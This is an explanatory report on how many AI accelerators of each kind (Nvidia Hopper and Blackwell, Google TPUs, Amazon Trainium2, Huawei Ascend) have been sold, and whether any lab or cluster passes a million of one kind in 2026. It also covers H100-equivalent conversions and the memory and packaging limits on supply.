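# AI chip counts at frontier labs, and whether one lab or cluster uses more than a million of one kind in 2026

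## What counts as a million chips of one kind

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers need accelerators to train a model, when many chips jointly adjust its parameters, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

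Whether one lab or cluster uses more than a million chips of a single kind in 2026 depends on definitions as well as counts. "Chip", "kind", "uses" and "in 2026" each have more than one common meaning, and the choice of meaning can change the count by a factor of two or more.

### The main product lines

Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs. Its Hopper generation began shipping in late 2022 with the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H200, a version with more memory, followed in 2024. The Blackwell generation arrived at the end of 2024. Its main models are the B200 and the B300, and most of these chips ship in the NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs. Rubin is the newest generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Rubin's first quarter of production shipments in the three months to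 25 October 2026.

Google designs its accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with the chip company Broadcom. It has tended to make cheaper chips for inference, such as the v5e and v6e, alongside larger ones for training, such as the v5p and v7. Amazon's accelerator line is Trainium, which it expanded largely for one customer, Anthropic. Trainium2 launched in late 2024, and Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon also sell accelerators.

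Forecasters count these chips because computing capacity limits what a lab can train and how many users it can serve. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip sales, ownership and use. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), how much of this capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it all influence the course of AI. The counts are also an input to projections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that if training runs kept growing on trend, the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s.

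Companies seldom publish the chip counts a forecaster needs. Amazon has given a chip count, OpenAI has given its electrical power in gigawatts, and Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but chip totals only occasionally. Comparing these figures requires converting between units, and the conversion depends on which chip each figure refers to.

### Five questions in one

"A million chips of one kind" can stand for any of these questions:

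1. Have vendors sold more than a million of them worldwide?
2. Does one lab have the use of more than a million?
3. Does one site hold more than a million?
4. Does one network link more than a million?
5. Does one training run employ more than a million?

Chips must be installed after they are sold before they can be used. Vendors book revenue on delivery, and a delivered chip may then sit in storage, in transit or in an unfinished data hall. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation. When sales are growing quickly, a lag of that size makes a large difference to the number of chips in operation on any given day.

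Use also differs from ownership. Cloud companies own nearly all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, while Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business, such as advertising. The number of chips Google buys is therefore not the number Google DeepMind uses. Epoch AI counts a chip as used when a lab has it available, even if it is idle for part of the day.

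A lab's chips are usually spread across several sites, and one site may serve several labs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users of SpaceXAI's Memphis data center of that name: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. A site can therefore hold more chips than any single user has there.

Chips in the same data center are not necessarily networked into one cluster. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they have a common owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. A network can also connect chips at different sites. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) described the older Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster" in September 2025, but treated Google separately because it trains across several data centers. Colossus 1's roughly 230,000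 GPUs were a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, so the cluster's total was not a count of one kind.

A linked cluster doesn't have to work on a single job, either. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 chips, for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Epoch AI infers from this that Meta may not have used the whole cluster for a full training run. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) warns more generally that operators can divide a data center among users or run many workloads in it at once.

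Some answers follow from others. If vendors have sold fewer than a million of a chip, the answer to all five questions is no. If one lab trains a model on a million of them at once, that lab has access to a million and a network links them, though they may be at several sites. These inferences don't work in reverse. For example, vendors may have sold millions of a chip, but only a hundred thousand to each of dozens of buyers.

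### Two deadlines and three widths of "kind"

"By 2026" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. A lab could have a million Rubin chips only under the second reading, because Nvidia had only samples in 2025. Even then, chips that ship late in 2026 may not be running by 31 December. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that its largest cloud customers brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell systems took. This is Nvidia's own figure, and it covers only its best-prepared customers.

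Companies rarely disclose chip counts exactly on the deadline. On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI points to two ambiguities: the number seems to describe early February rather than the end of December, and "landed" may mean delivered or operating. The figure is high enough that neither ambiguity threatens the conclusion that the total had passed a million around the turn of the year, though both would if it were 1.05 million.

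Estimates also call for caution, because most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. A central estimate therefore has to be near 1.5 million before the low end exceeds a million. Plans are even weaker evidence, since an owner can delay a building or a vendor can deliver late.

"One kind" of chip can mean a single model, such as the B200 or Trainium2; a generation, such as Blackwell; or a family, such as all TPUs or all Nvidia GPUs. The choice can determine whether a count passes one million. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s through October 2025, so the B300 alone fell short of a million, while the Blackwell generation exceeded 2.5 million.

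Unless qualified, "kind" here means a single chip model. The evidence is not always that precise. Nvidia has never reported H100 and H200 sales separately, and Epoch AI groups the two together, as it does the B200 and the less powerful B100. These groups barely distort the count, because the chips in them are similar or one of them is rare. Counting a whole chip family is more misleading. A count of "TPUs", for example, combines the v6e, which costs Google an estimated $4,100, with the v7, which costs it an estimated $12,000.

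### The H100-equivalent

To compare unlike chips, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The measure takes the peak rate at which a chip performs 8-bit operations, that is, arithmetic on numbers eight binary digits long, and divides it by the rate of the H100, which is 1,979 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is a trillion operations):

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP per second)

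Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most common chip of 2023 and 2024, and the 8-bit format because labs now use it widely for both inference and training. Other formats would usually give similar ratios, since halving the length of the numbers tends to double the rate on every chip. Nvidia's data sheets normally list rates "with sparsity", a technique that skips part of the arithmetic, which doubles the figure. The H100's listed rate, for example, is 3,958 teraFLOP per second. Halving the listed rate for one chip but not for another makes the comparison wrong by a factor of two.

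Trainium2 performs 1,299 teraFLOP per second and an H100 performs 1,979, so one Trainium2 chip is about 0.66 H100e. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system is 2.53 H100e.

Electrical power needs a similar conversion. Besides the accelerators, a server contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, and a data center also needs network switches and storage. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 for the other computing equipment. This gives 1,453 W per H100 (1,275 W × 1.14) and 2,090 W per GB200 (1,833 W × 1.14). The result is IT power, which leaves out cooling. The Trainium2 value, 871 W, is less certain because Amazon has published no specification and Epoch AI derived the number from its modelling of data centers.

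| One million of | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | Computing capacity | IT power | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | 1.00 million H100e | 1.45 GW | about 690 |
| GB200 (counted as single GPUs) | 2.53 | 2,090 W | 2.53 million H100e | 2.09 GW | about 1,210 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | 0.66 million H100e | 0.87 GW | about 750 |

Half a million GB200 GPUs have a computing capacity of about 1.27 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice that of a million Trainium2 chips. They need about 1.05 GW of IT power, while a million H100s need 1.45 GW. About 260,000 GB200s would match the million Trainium2s. A lab with more than a million chips of one kind may therefore have less computing capacity than a rival with far fewer. A report of "a million H100-equivalents" is not evidence of a million chips, since about 395,000 GB200s provide that capacity.

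Buying the weaker chip can still make sense. According to Epoch AI, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, compared with a price of more than $20,000 for an H100. This compares Amazon's cost with Nvidia's selling price, but the gap is wide enough to explain why a cloud company would fill a campus with chips that have two-thirds of an H100's computing power.

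Power figures for the same chips also depend on where the power is measured. Epoch AI estimates that a million GB200 GPUs draw about 1.2 GW on their own, and that their servers draw 1.53 times as much, or 1.83 GW. All the computing equipment needs 2.09 GW. Cooling and other overhead multiply that by a default factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so the facility needs between 2.5 and 2.9 GW. The largest data center that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had about 1.04 GW of IT power.

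The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures performance on paper. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and memory matters a good deal for large models. The measure also leaves out the connections between chips. In an October 2025 speech (transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that a Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack delivered ten times the performance of an H200 on a SemiAnalysis inference benchmark. Measured in H100e, the ratio between the two chips is 2.53. Huang was selling the product, and he attributed much of the gain to the way the rack spreads one model over 72 GPUs, so the figure is weak evidence about other workloads. But it suggests that H100e can understate the inference performance of newer systems.

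### Dies, packages and superchips

Chip makers cut silicon wafers into pieces called dies. A package is the finished component, with its memory attached. A Hopper package has one compute die, so counting dies or packages gives the same number. A Blackwell package has two compute dies, and so does a Rubin package, as TrendForce (2025) reported when Nvidia first showed Rubin.

In the same speech, on 28 October 2025, Huang announced that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting dies. The small print on his slide listed Blackwell and Rubin as "2 GPUs per chip", and he told the audience that each Blackwell "has two GPUs in it in one large package". The figure therefore meant 3 million packages, which is how Epoch AI reads it. The press report *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip* (Sun, 2025) repeated the 6 million figure without this caveat.

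Nvidia's revenue was too low for it to have sold 6 million packages. At the $33,000 to $42,000 that Epoch AI assumes for each GB200 package, 6 million would have brought in roughly $200 billion to $250 billion. Nvidia's revenue from all computing products was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and Blackwell revenue was about $11 billion in the quarter before that. Even 3 million packages is a little high for that revenue. Epoch AI's model gives about 2.54 million, and Epoch AI leaves the difference unresolved.

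The change of unit also affects comparisons between generations. Huang compared 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, shipped or on order through 2026, with 4 million Hoppers over that generation's whole life, both excluding China. That is five times as many dies but only two and a half times as many packages. Counting dies is reasonable in one respect, since one Blackwell die is worth about 1.27 H100e and is therefore closer to an H100 than the whole package is. But Nvidia does not count this way consistently. Later in the speech Huang spoke of "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs", yet he also said the NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, although it has 72 packages and 144 dies. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey, likewise states that it counts Blackwell systems by GPU dies but then counts one rack as 72.

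The name GB200 is ambiguous by another factor of two. Strictly, it means a "superchip", a board that joins two B200 packages to one CPU, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 of them. But Epoch AI found that industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 B200 GPUs. A "million GB200s" could therefore be a million dies (1.27 million H100e), a million packages (2.53 million) or a million superchips (5.06 million). For example, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, announced "550k GB200s & GB300s" for Colossus 2 without giving the unit, in a post quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. By contrast, the clusters in SpaceX's stock-market filing, as listed by Epoch AI, add up to at least 440,000 processors.

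## How many chips of each kind have been sold

Seven kinds of AI chip had passed a million units by the end of 2025. Four are Nvidia's: the H100 and H200 (counted together), the B200, the B300 and the H20, a weakened Hopper chip for the Chinese market. The others are Google's TPU v5e and v6e and Amazon's Trainium2. Trainium2 is the only one with a count from its maker. Nvidia has given totals only for whole generations, and Google does not disclose TPU volumes. The figures for the other six are estimates, mostly by Epoch AI.

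Those estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database that opened in January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates its latest update to 24 November 2026. The database counts chips when they are delivered, including any that owners have since retired. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their own chips, so for them a "sale" means delivery from the firms that help make the chips.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

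Nvidia publishes its revenue from computing products every quarter, separately from networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from that revenue to a number of chips. The researchers deduct a few percent for software and cloud services, split the rest among products using what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divide each product's revenue by its average price:

units sold = computing revenue × hardware share × product's share ÷ average price per chip

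The quarter that ended on 26 January 2025 is the easiest to estimate because Nvidia gave a dollar figure for Blackwell sales, $11 billion. Nearly all of these chips were B200s, since the B300 did not yet exist. At about $37,000 per chip, the midpoint of Epoch AI's price range, $11 billion is about 297,000 chips. The low end of the range, $33,000, gives 333,000, and the high end, $42,000, gives 262,000. About five-sevenths of the fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so about 212,000 of the chips count toward the last calendar quarter of that year. Epoch AI's own table lists 201,000 for that calendar quarter, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

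The next quarter is more typical, since Nvidia mostly gave percentages of revenue rather than dollar amounts. It put Blackwell at nearly 70% of computing revenue. H20 sales were $4.6 billion, or about 13%, which implies a total of roughly $35 billion. That leaves about 17% for the H100 and H200. At Epoch AI's prices, the quarter's sales come to about 660,000 B200s, 400,000 H20s and 230,000 H100s and H200s. The H20 made up almost a third of the chips but only 13% of revenue, because it cost only about $11,400. For a low-priced chip, an error of a few percentage points in its share of revenue can change the estimated unit count a lot.

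Prices are the least reliable input to these estimates. Published H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, and it is often unclear whether they cover the chip alone or a share of a complete server. Nvidia sells some chips inside servers it assembles, so part of its computing revenue comes from other components. For an NVL72 rack of B200s, the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip, while SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Epoch AI uses a lower range for the B200 because some of that money goes to Nvidia's networking division. It puts the B300 higher, at $38,000 to $49,000, mainly because that chip has about 100 gigabytes more memory.

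The model's estimates can be checked against Nvidia's own totals through October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million H100s and H200s, compared with Jensen Huang's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, compared with his figure of 3 million.

The Hopper estimate is only 8% too high, partly because Epoch AI calibrated it against Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch AI's division of Nvidia's revenue assigns about $126 billion to these chips, whereas Huang spoke of $100 billion for 4 million of them, or $25,000 each. At that price, $126 billion would buy 5 million chips, a quarter more than Nvidia disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price estimates above what reports alone would have supported. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a further adjustment in January 2026, when fixing a programming error produced a count higher than Nvidia's and Epoch AI raised its price estimates again, leaving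 the total almost unchanged. Without a disclosure to calibrate against, a revenue model could easily be out by 25%.

Blackwell is a better test, because Epoch AI made no adjustment for the 15% gap there. The low and high ends of its quarterly estimates add up to 2.2 million and just under 3.0 million, so Huang's figure is slightly above the range. Epoch AI may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but that can explain less than half of the gap. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers are worth about $8 billion, enough for only about 210,000 Blackwells, and the shortfall is 460,000. Lower prices would have to explain the rest, for example if Nvidia sold more of the cheaper B100s and standalone B200s than Epoch AI assumes.

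Another remark from Nvidia gives weak support for a higher count. In spring 2025, it said that the largest cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. At that rate, they would deploy about 900,000 chips in a quarter, while Epoch AI's table has about 650,000 Blackwells for the second quarter. The support is weak because the rate may not have held for the whole quarter.

For the two generations together, the model's estimate is 6.84 million chips, 2% below Nvidia's figure of 7 million. Nvidia's total volume is therefore better established than the number of chips of each kind, which is the number needed to judge whether a single kind passes a threshold.

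The central estimate is that Nvidia had sold 940,000 B300s by 26 October 2025, averaging about 6,900 a day over the quarter ending that day. At that rate, the total would have reached a million in early November. Under the low estimate of 800,000 chips and 5,900 a day, it would have reached a million around the end of November. If the model undercounts the B300 as much as it does Blackwell as a whole, sales had already passed a million in October.

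### Google's TPUs: a price built up from cost

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI estimates how much Google spends on them. The price per chip isn't public, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding a profit margin to what Broadcom pays to have each chip made.

Broadcom had about $20 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives have said custom accelerators made up roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, and networking chips the rest. Analysts attribute around 90% of the custom accelerator revenue to Google, which implies about $12 billion for TPUs. The evidence on the split between customers is firmer for 2024. Custom accelerators brought in $8 billion to $8.5 billion that year, and Meta reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief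 executive sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

The manufacturing cost has four parts: the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it, the advanced packaging that joins the two, and auxiliary items such as the circuit board, power delivery and testing. For the v7, Google's seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI arrives at $4,600 to $5,500. The price then follows from the margin, which is the share of the price that Broadcom keeps as gross profit:

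price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI estimates a median price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7, allowing for profit margins of 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60%, and about $14,300 at 65%. The news outlet The Information also reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. A semiconductor research firm put the price at only $8,000, though its figures for three older TPUs agree closely with Epoch AI's. If that firm is right, the same spending bought 50% more v7s than Epoch AI estimates.

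The mix of generations makes even more difference. Twelve billion dollars would buy 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100 each, or 1 million v7s. Google does not publish the mix, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, who indicate that production lines switch quickly from one generation to the next, with little of the overlap common at Nvidia. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model to include faster switching and lower profit margins, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing capacity by 36%. Capacity rose more because the new estimate included more v6e chips and fewer v5e, and a v6e is more than four times as powerful as a v5e.

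Under these assumptions, Google had received about 2.4 million v5e chips by the time production ended and about 2.3 million v6e chips by early November 2025. The low end of each estimate is well above a million. The estimate for the v5p is only about 660,000, with a high end of 960,000.

The v7 had barely begun shipping by early November 2025, with about 80,000 units. TPU output has grown a great deal since then. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. This is presumably Broadcom's fiscal quarter, which ended at the start of August, because the company had not reported a later quarter when the estimate was published on 4 November.

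Their figures put the quarter's output at two million H100e across 800,000 chips, or 2.5 H100e per chip. A v7 is worth 2.3 and a v6e 0.9, so most of the chips must have been v7s or something stronger. The previous quarter's average was about 2.1, which means around 390,000 chips were v7s if Broadcom shipped only v6e and v7 chips then. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that production shipments of the next generation, the TPU 8i, began in the quarter to August. Unless the newer chips already made up most of the output, v7 shipments probably passed a million by August 2026.

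The model is harder to apply in 2026 than before. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive on growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, in addition to Google's own orders. Google's share can no longer be calculated by subtracting one small customer, and not every TPU that Broadcom ships belongs to Google.

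### Trainium2: a disclosure and an overestimate

Amazon said on 5 February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", so estimating their number requires little modelling. On the earnings call, the company said "over 1.4 million". Epoch AI estimates 1.4 million as of the end of 2025, with an uncertainty of perhaps 10% because the date and wording are unclear.

A month earlier, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, 1.8 times the disclosed figure. Epoch noted in the January edition of its sales table that its researchers were "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million.

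The error came from extrapolating from individual data centers to a world total. Amazon reports no separate revenue for Trainium, so Epoch AI began with Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centers for Anthropic. From satellite images and company statements, it estimated that at the end of 2025 there were about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the Indiana campus and 320,000 at the Mississippi one, or 1.03 million in all. To estimate the world total, it also needed two unpublished figures, the share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips at these two sites and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips. In a later account of the method, Epoch AI puts the first at 70% to 85%. It puts the second at 60% to 90% and calls that range a rough guess.

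total = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

The total is 1.35 million with the highest shares, 85% and 90%, and 2.46 million with the lowest, 70% and 60%. The high estimate is nearly double the low one, even without any error in the satellite estimates. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of this range, so either the two campuses held about three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips or Epoch AI overestimated the number of chips in the buildings.

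An estimate based on factory output was more accurate. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity reserved at TSMC to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. Adding Epoch AI's current estimate of about 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million. The agreement may be partly luck, since the forecast was early and chips are made before they are delivered. But a forecast of factory output covers every customer, so it doesn't require guessing who uses which chips. Counts from known sites are more useful as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

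Epoch AI's timeline puts Trainium2 at about 750,000 chips by mid-2025 and over a million in the second half of that year. There is little evidence about Amazon's older chips. Estimates for 2024 range from 200,000 to about a million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips combined, which does not establish that any one model reached a million. As of February 2026, Epoch AI had left out Trainium3 for lack of information.

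### Huawei, AMD and the smaller vendors

Huawei's main AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. Epoch AI has no revenue model for them and combines other analysts' estimates. Most of these estimates put the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 units in 2024, although the Financial Times reported 200,000.

Estimates for 2025 differ far more:

- SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C.
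- The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each.
- Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C.
- The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips in total, possibly counting only those made entirely in China.

Epoch AI gives most weight to SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold around 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the 910C by the end of 2025. Neither model had reached a million, although the two together had. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei planned to double 910C output in 2026. If it does, the 910C's total by the end of 2026 would be about 950,000 using Bloomberg's figure for 2025, or 1.25 million using Epoch AI's.

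Other vendors' totals are much smaller. AMD's best seller, the MI300X, reached about half a million units by September 2025. Cambricon is unusual in publishing unit numbers. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025 across all products, and Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 of them to its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own accelerators, spread over several generations.

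### The kinds past a million

The table lists every kind of chip that has passed a million or come close. Except in the Trainium2 and Rubin rows, the numbers are sums of the quarterly figures in the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data. Each range runs from the sum of the quarterly 5th percentiles to the sum of the quarterly 95th percentiles, which is somewhat too wide if errors in different quarters partly cancel. They may not cancel much, because a wrong estimate of price or margin affects many quarters in the same way.

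| Kind | Counted to | Units in millions (range) | Basis | Passed one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | October 2025 | 4.3 (3.6–5.1) | Revenue ÷ price; Nvidia disclosed 4 million | Early 2024 |
| TPU v5e | March 2025 | 2.4 (1.6–3.3) | Google's spending ÷ modelled price | Early 2024 |
| TPU v6e | November 2025 | 2.3 (1.7–2.9) | Google's spending ÷ modelled price | Spring 2025 |
| B200 (with B100) | October 2025 | 1.6 (1.4–1.9) | Revenue ÷ price | Spring 2025 |
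| H20 | September 2025 | 1.5 (1.2–1.9) | Revenue ÷ price | Early 2025 |
| Trainium2 | Turn of 2025–26 | 1.4 (1.3–1.5) | Amazon's disclosure | Second half of 2025 |
| B300 | October 2025 | 0.94 (0.8–1.1) | Revenue ÷ price | November 2025, by extrapolation |
| TPU v7 | November 2025 | 0.08 (0.04–0.12) | Google's spending ÷ modelled price | Probably by August 2026 |
| A100 | 2022 and 2023 only | 0.90 (0.7–1.2) | Revenue ÷ price | Probably, with sales before 2022 |
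| TPU v5p | June 2025 | 0.66 (0.4–0.96) | Google's spending ÷ modelled price | No |
| Ascend 910C | December 2025 | 0.65 (0.5–0.8) | Analysts' estimates | Not by that date |
| Ascend 910B | December 2025 | 0.60 (0.5–0.8) | Analysts' estimates | Not by that date |
| Rubin | October 2026 | Below 0.5 | Revenue ÷ B300 price | Not by that date |

Nvidia has very likely sold more than a million A100s, its main AI chip before the H100. The database includes about 900,000, but it starts in 2022, and Nvidia had been shipping the chip since June 2020. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips last three to six years, so some of these A100s may no longer be running.

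Judging by Nvidia's revenue, Rubin sales through 25 October 2026 probably total fewer than 465,000 packages. Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of July, according to Epoch AI, and Tom's Hardware reported $20 billion for the quarter to 25 October. At the B300's price of about $43,000, that would buy 465,000 packages, but Rubin should cost more because it is newer and faster.

Some kinds of chip that number more than a million add little computing power. The 1.5 million H20s have the computing power of about 224,000 H100s, or fewer than 90,000 B200s. The 2.4 million TPU v5e chips have the computing power of less than half a million H100s.

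### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this figure to 8 January 2026. Later in 2026, Epoch AI gave about 20 million for the end of 2025. Both numbers are often quoted as the stock at the end of 2025. Most of the difference between them comes from missing months and changed assumptions, so comparing them does not show that the stock grew by a third.

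The 28 January edition already totals 18.1 million H100e. The revised TPU model accounts for around 0.8 million of the increase over the first edition. Much of the rest may be rounding, because the first edition's "more than 15 million" was only a lower bound.

The January data also missed part of the last three months of 2025, because Nvidia's latest quarter had closed on 26 October and Broadcom's on 2 November. The table held only 1.5 million H100e for those three months, while Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 4.5 million: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, and smaller amounts from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Filling in the missing weeks adds 3 million. The lower Trainium2 count, which Epoch AI adopted on 23 March 2026, removes about 0.6 million from the earlier quarters. This brings the total to 20.5 million, in line with the later figure.

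The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the capacity of all chips sold, in peak 8-bit operations, was 2.6 times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. With the Trainium2 correction, the January table implies about 12.2 million H100e in mid-2025, so the mid-2026 total was roughly 32 million. This estimate combines two editions of the data and could be off by a few million.

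Blackwell chips made up half of that capacity, or about 16 million H100e, which is around 6.3 million packages at 2.53 H100e each. The same report breaks Blackwell down by model, using an Epoch AI index of how many requests a chip can serve at once. By that index, B300 systems provided 47% of the world's capacity and B200 systems 26%. Chips with more memory score higher on the index, so the B300's share of units is smaller than its share of capacity. These figures imply that Nvidia had sold at most about 4 million B300s and at least 2.2 million B200s by mid-2026.

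## What limits production and installation in 2026

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are the tightest limits on AI chip production in 2026. Neither keeps a leading chip below a million units, since analysts expect Nvidia to have enough capacity to produce a million packages in less than two months. The shortages mainly slow the growth of new models such as Rubin. Installation then delays each chip by roughly six weeks to six months, so fewer chips are running at the end of the year than vendors have sold.

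TSMC makes an accelerator's compute dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make its memory. TSMC then joins them in one package using a process called CoWoS. Server makers build the packages into racks, and a data center operator connects the racks to power and cooling. In its model of chip components, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a die about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging it about eight weeks before the sale. If installation takes another quarter, a chip running on 31 December 2026 left the vendor by the end of September, entered packaging by early August and contains dies that TSMC finished by late July.

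### Compute dies

TSMC makes Blackwell dies on a version of its 5-nanometre process. Rubin, the TPU v7 and Trainium3 use the newer 3-nanometre process, which phone and PC makers also want. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's capacity on these advanced processes in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the supply of dies limited production less than memory or packaging did in 2024 and 2025, because chip designers could outbid other customers for capacity instead of waiting for new factories.

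SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* puts AI's share of 3-nanometre output in 2026 at just under 60%, counting host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. TrendForce puts it at 36%, and a narrower definition may explain part of the gap.

Even so, a million chips of one kind would need only a modest share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC completed about 400,000 of these wafers in the last quarter of 2025. A million Rubin packages contain two million dies. At an assumed 30 usable dies per wafer, they would take about 67,000 wafers, or a sixth of that quarter's output.

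Every chip designer wants to expand at once. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that TSMC admits it cannot meet all demand. By July 2026, TSMC needed 1.9 times as much manufacturing equipment as it had planned for in late 2025. Nvidia has some flexibility because its two current chip generations use different processes. TrendForce cites a report that Nvidia moved some wafer orders toward Blackwell rather than cutting them.

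### High-bandwidth memory

Memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers bought about two-thirds of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by value, in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. US export restrictions had cut off most Chinese buyers, and newer chips need far more memory, with 288 gigabytes in a B300 compared with 141 in an H200. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three memory makers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to continue through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

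Nvidia has the largest claim on this supply, with about 69% of it in 2025 and more than 75% by the end of the year. How many chips that allows depends on the number of memory stacks, each of which is a pile of memory dies that counts as one component:

packages = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per package

Epoch AI estimates that the world market for high-bandwidth memory was $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, that would buy about 747 million gigabytes. Each B300 uses eight 36-gigabyte stacks, so this is about 20.7 million stacks of the B300's size. Nvidia's share is about three-quarters, or 15.6 million stacks. Allowing for a 2% loss in packaging, that is enough for about 1.9 million B300s in a quarter, or 7.6 million in a year at that rate.

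The annual figure falls to 5.7 million if memory is priced at $20 per gigabyte and rises to 11.4 million at $10. The figure reflects the rate of supply at the end of 2025, and memory makers have been expanding since. But it is high enough to show that the memory shortage does not keep B300 production below a million.

Memory stacks vary in capacity, so counting them alone can be misleading. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024. That many stacks would fill 875,000 Blackwell packages. But if most were older 16-gigabyte stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, their total capacity would equal that of about 389,000 B300s.

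Rubin faces a shortage of HBM4, a newer type of memory that the older HBM3E cannot replace. The bank KeyBanc cut its forecast of Rubin output from 2 million units to 1.5 million because of HBM4 delays, according to *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*.

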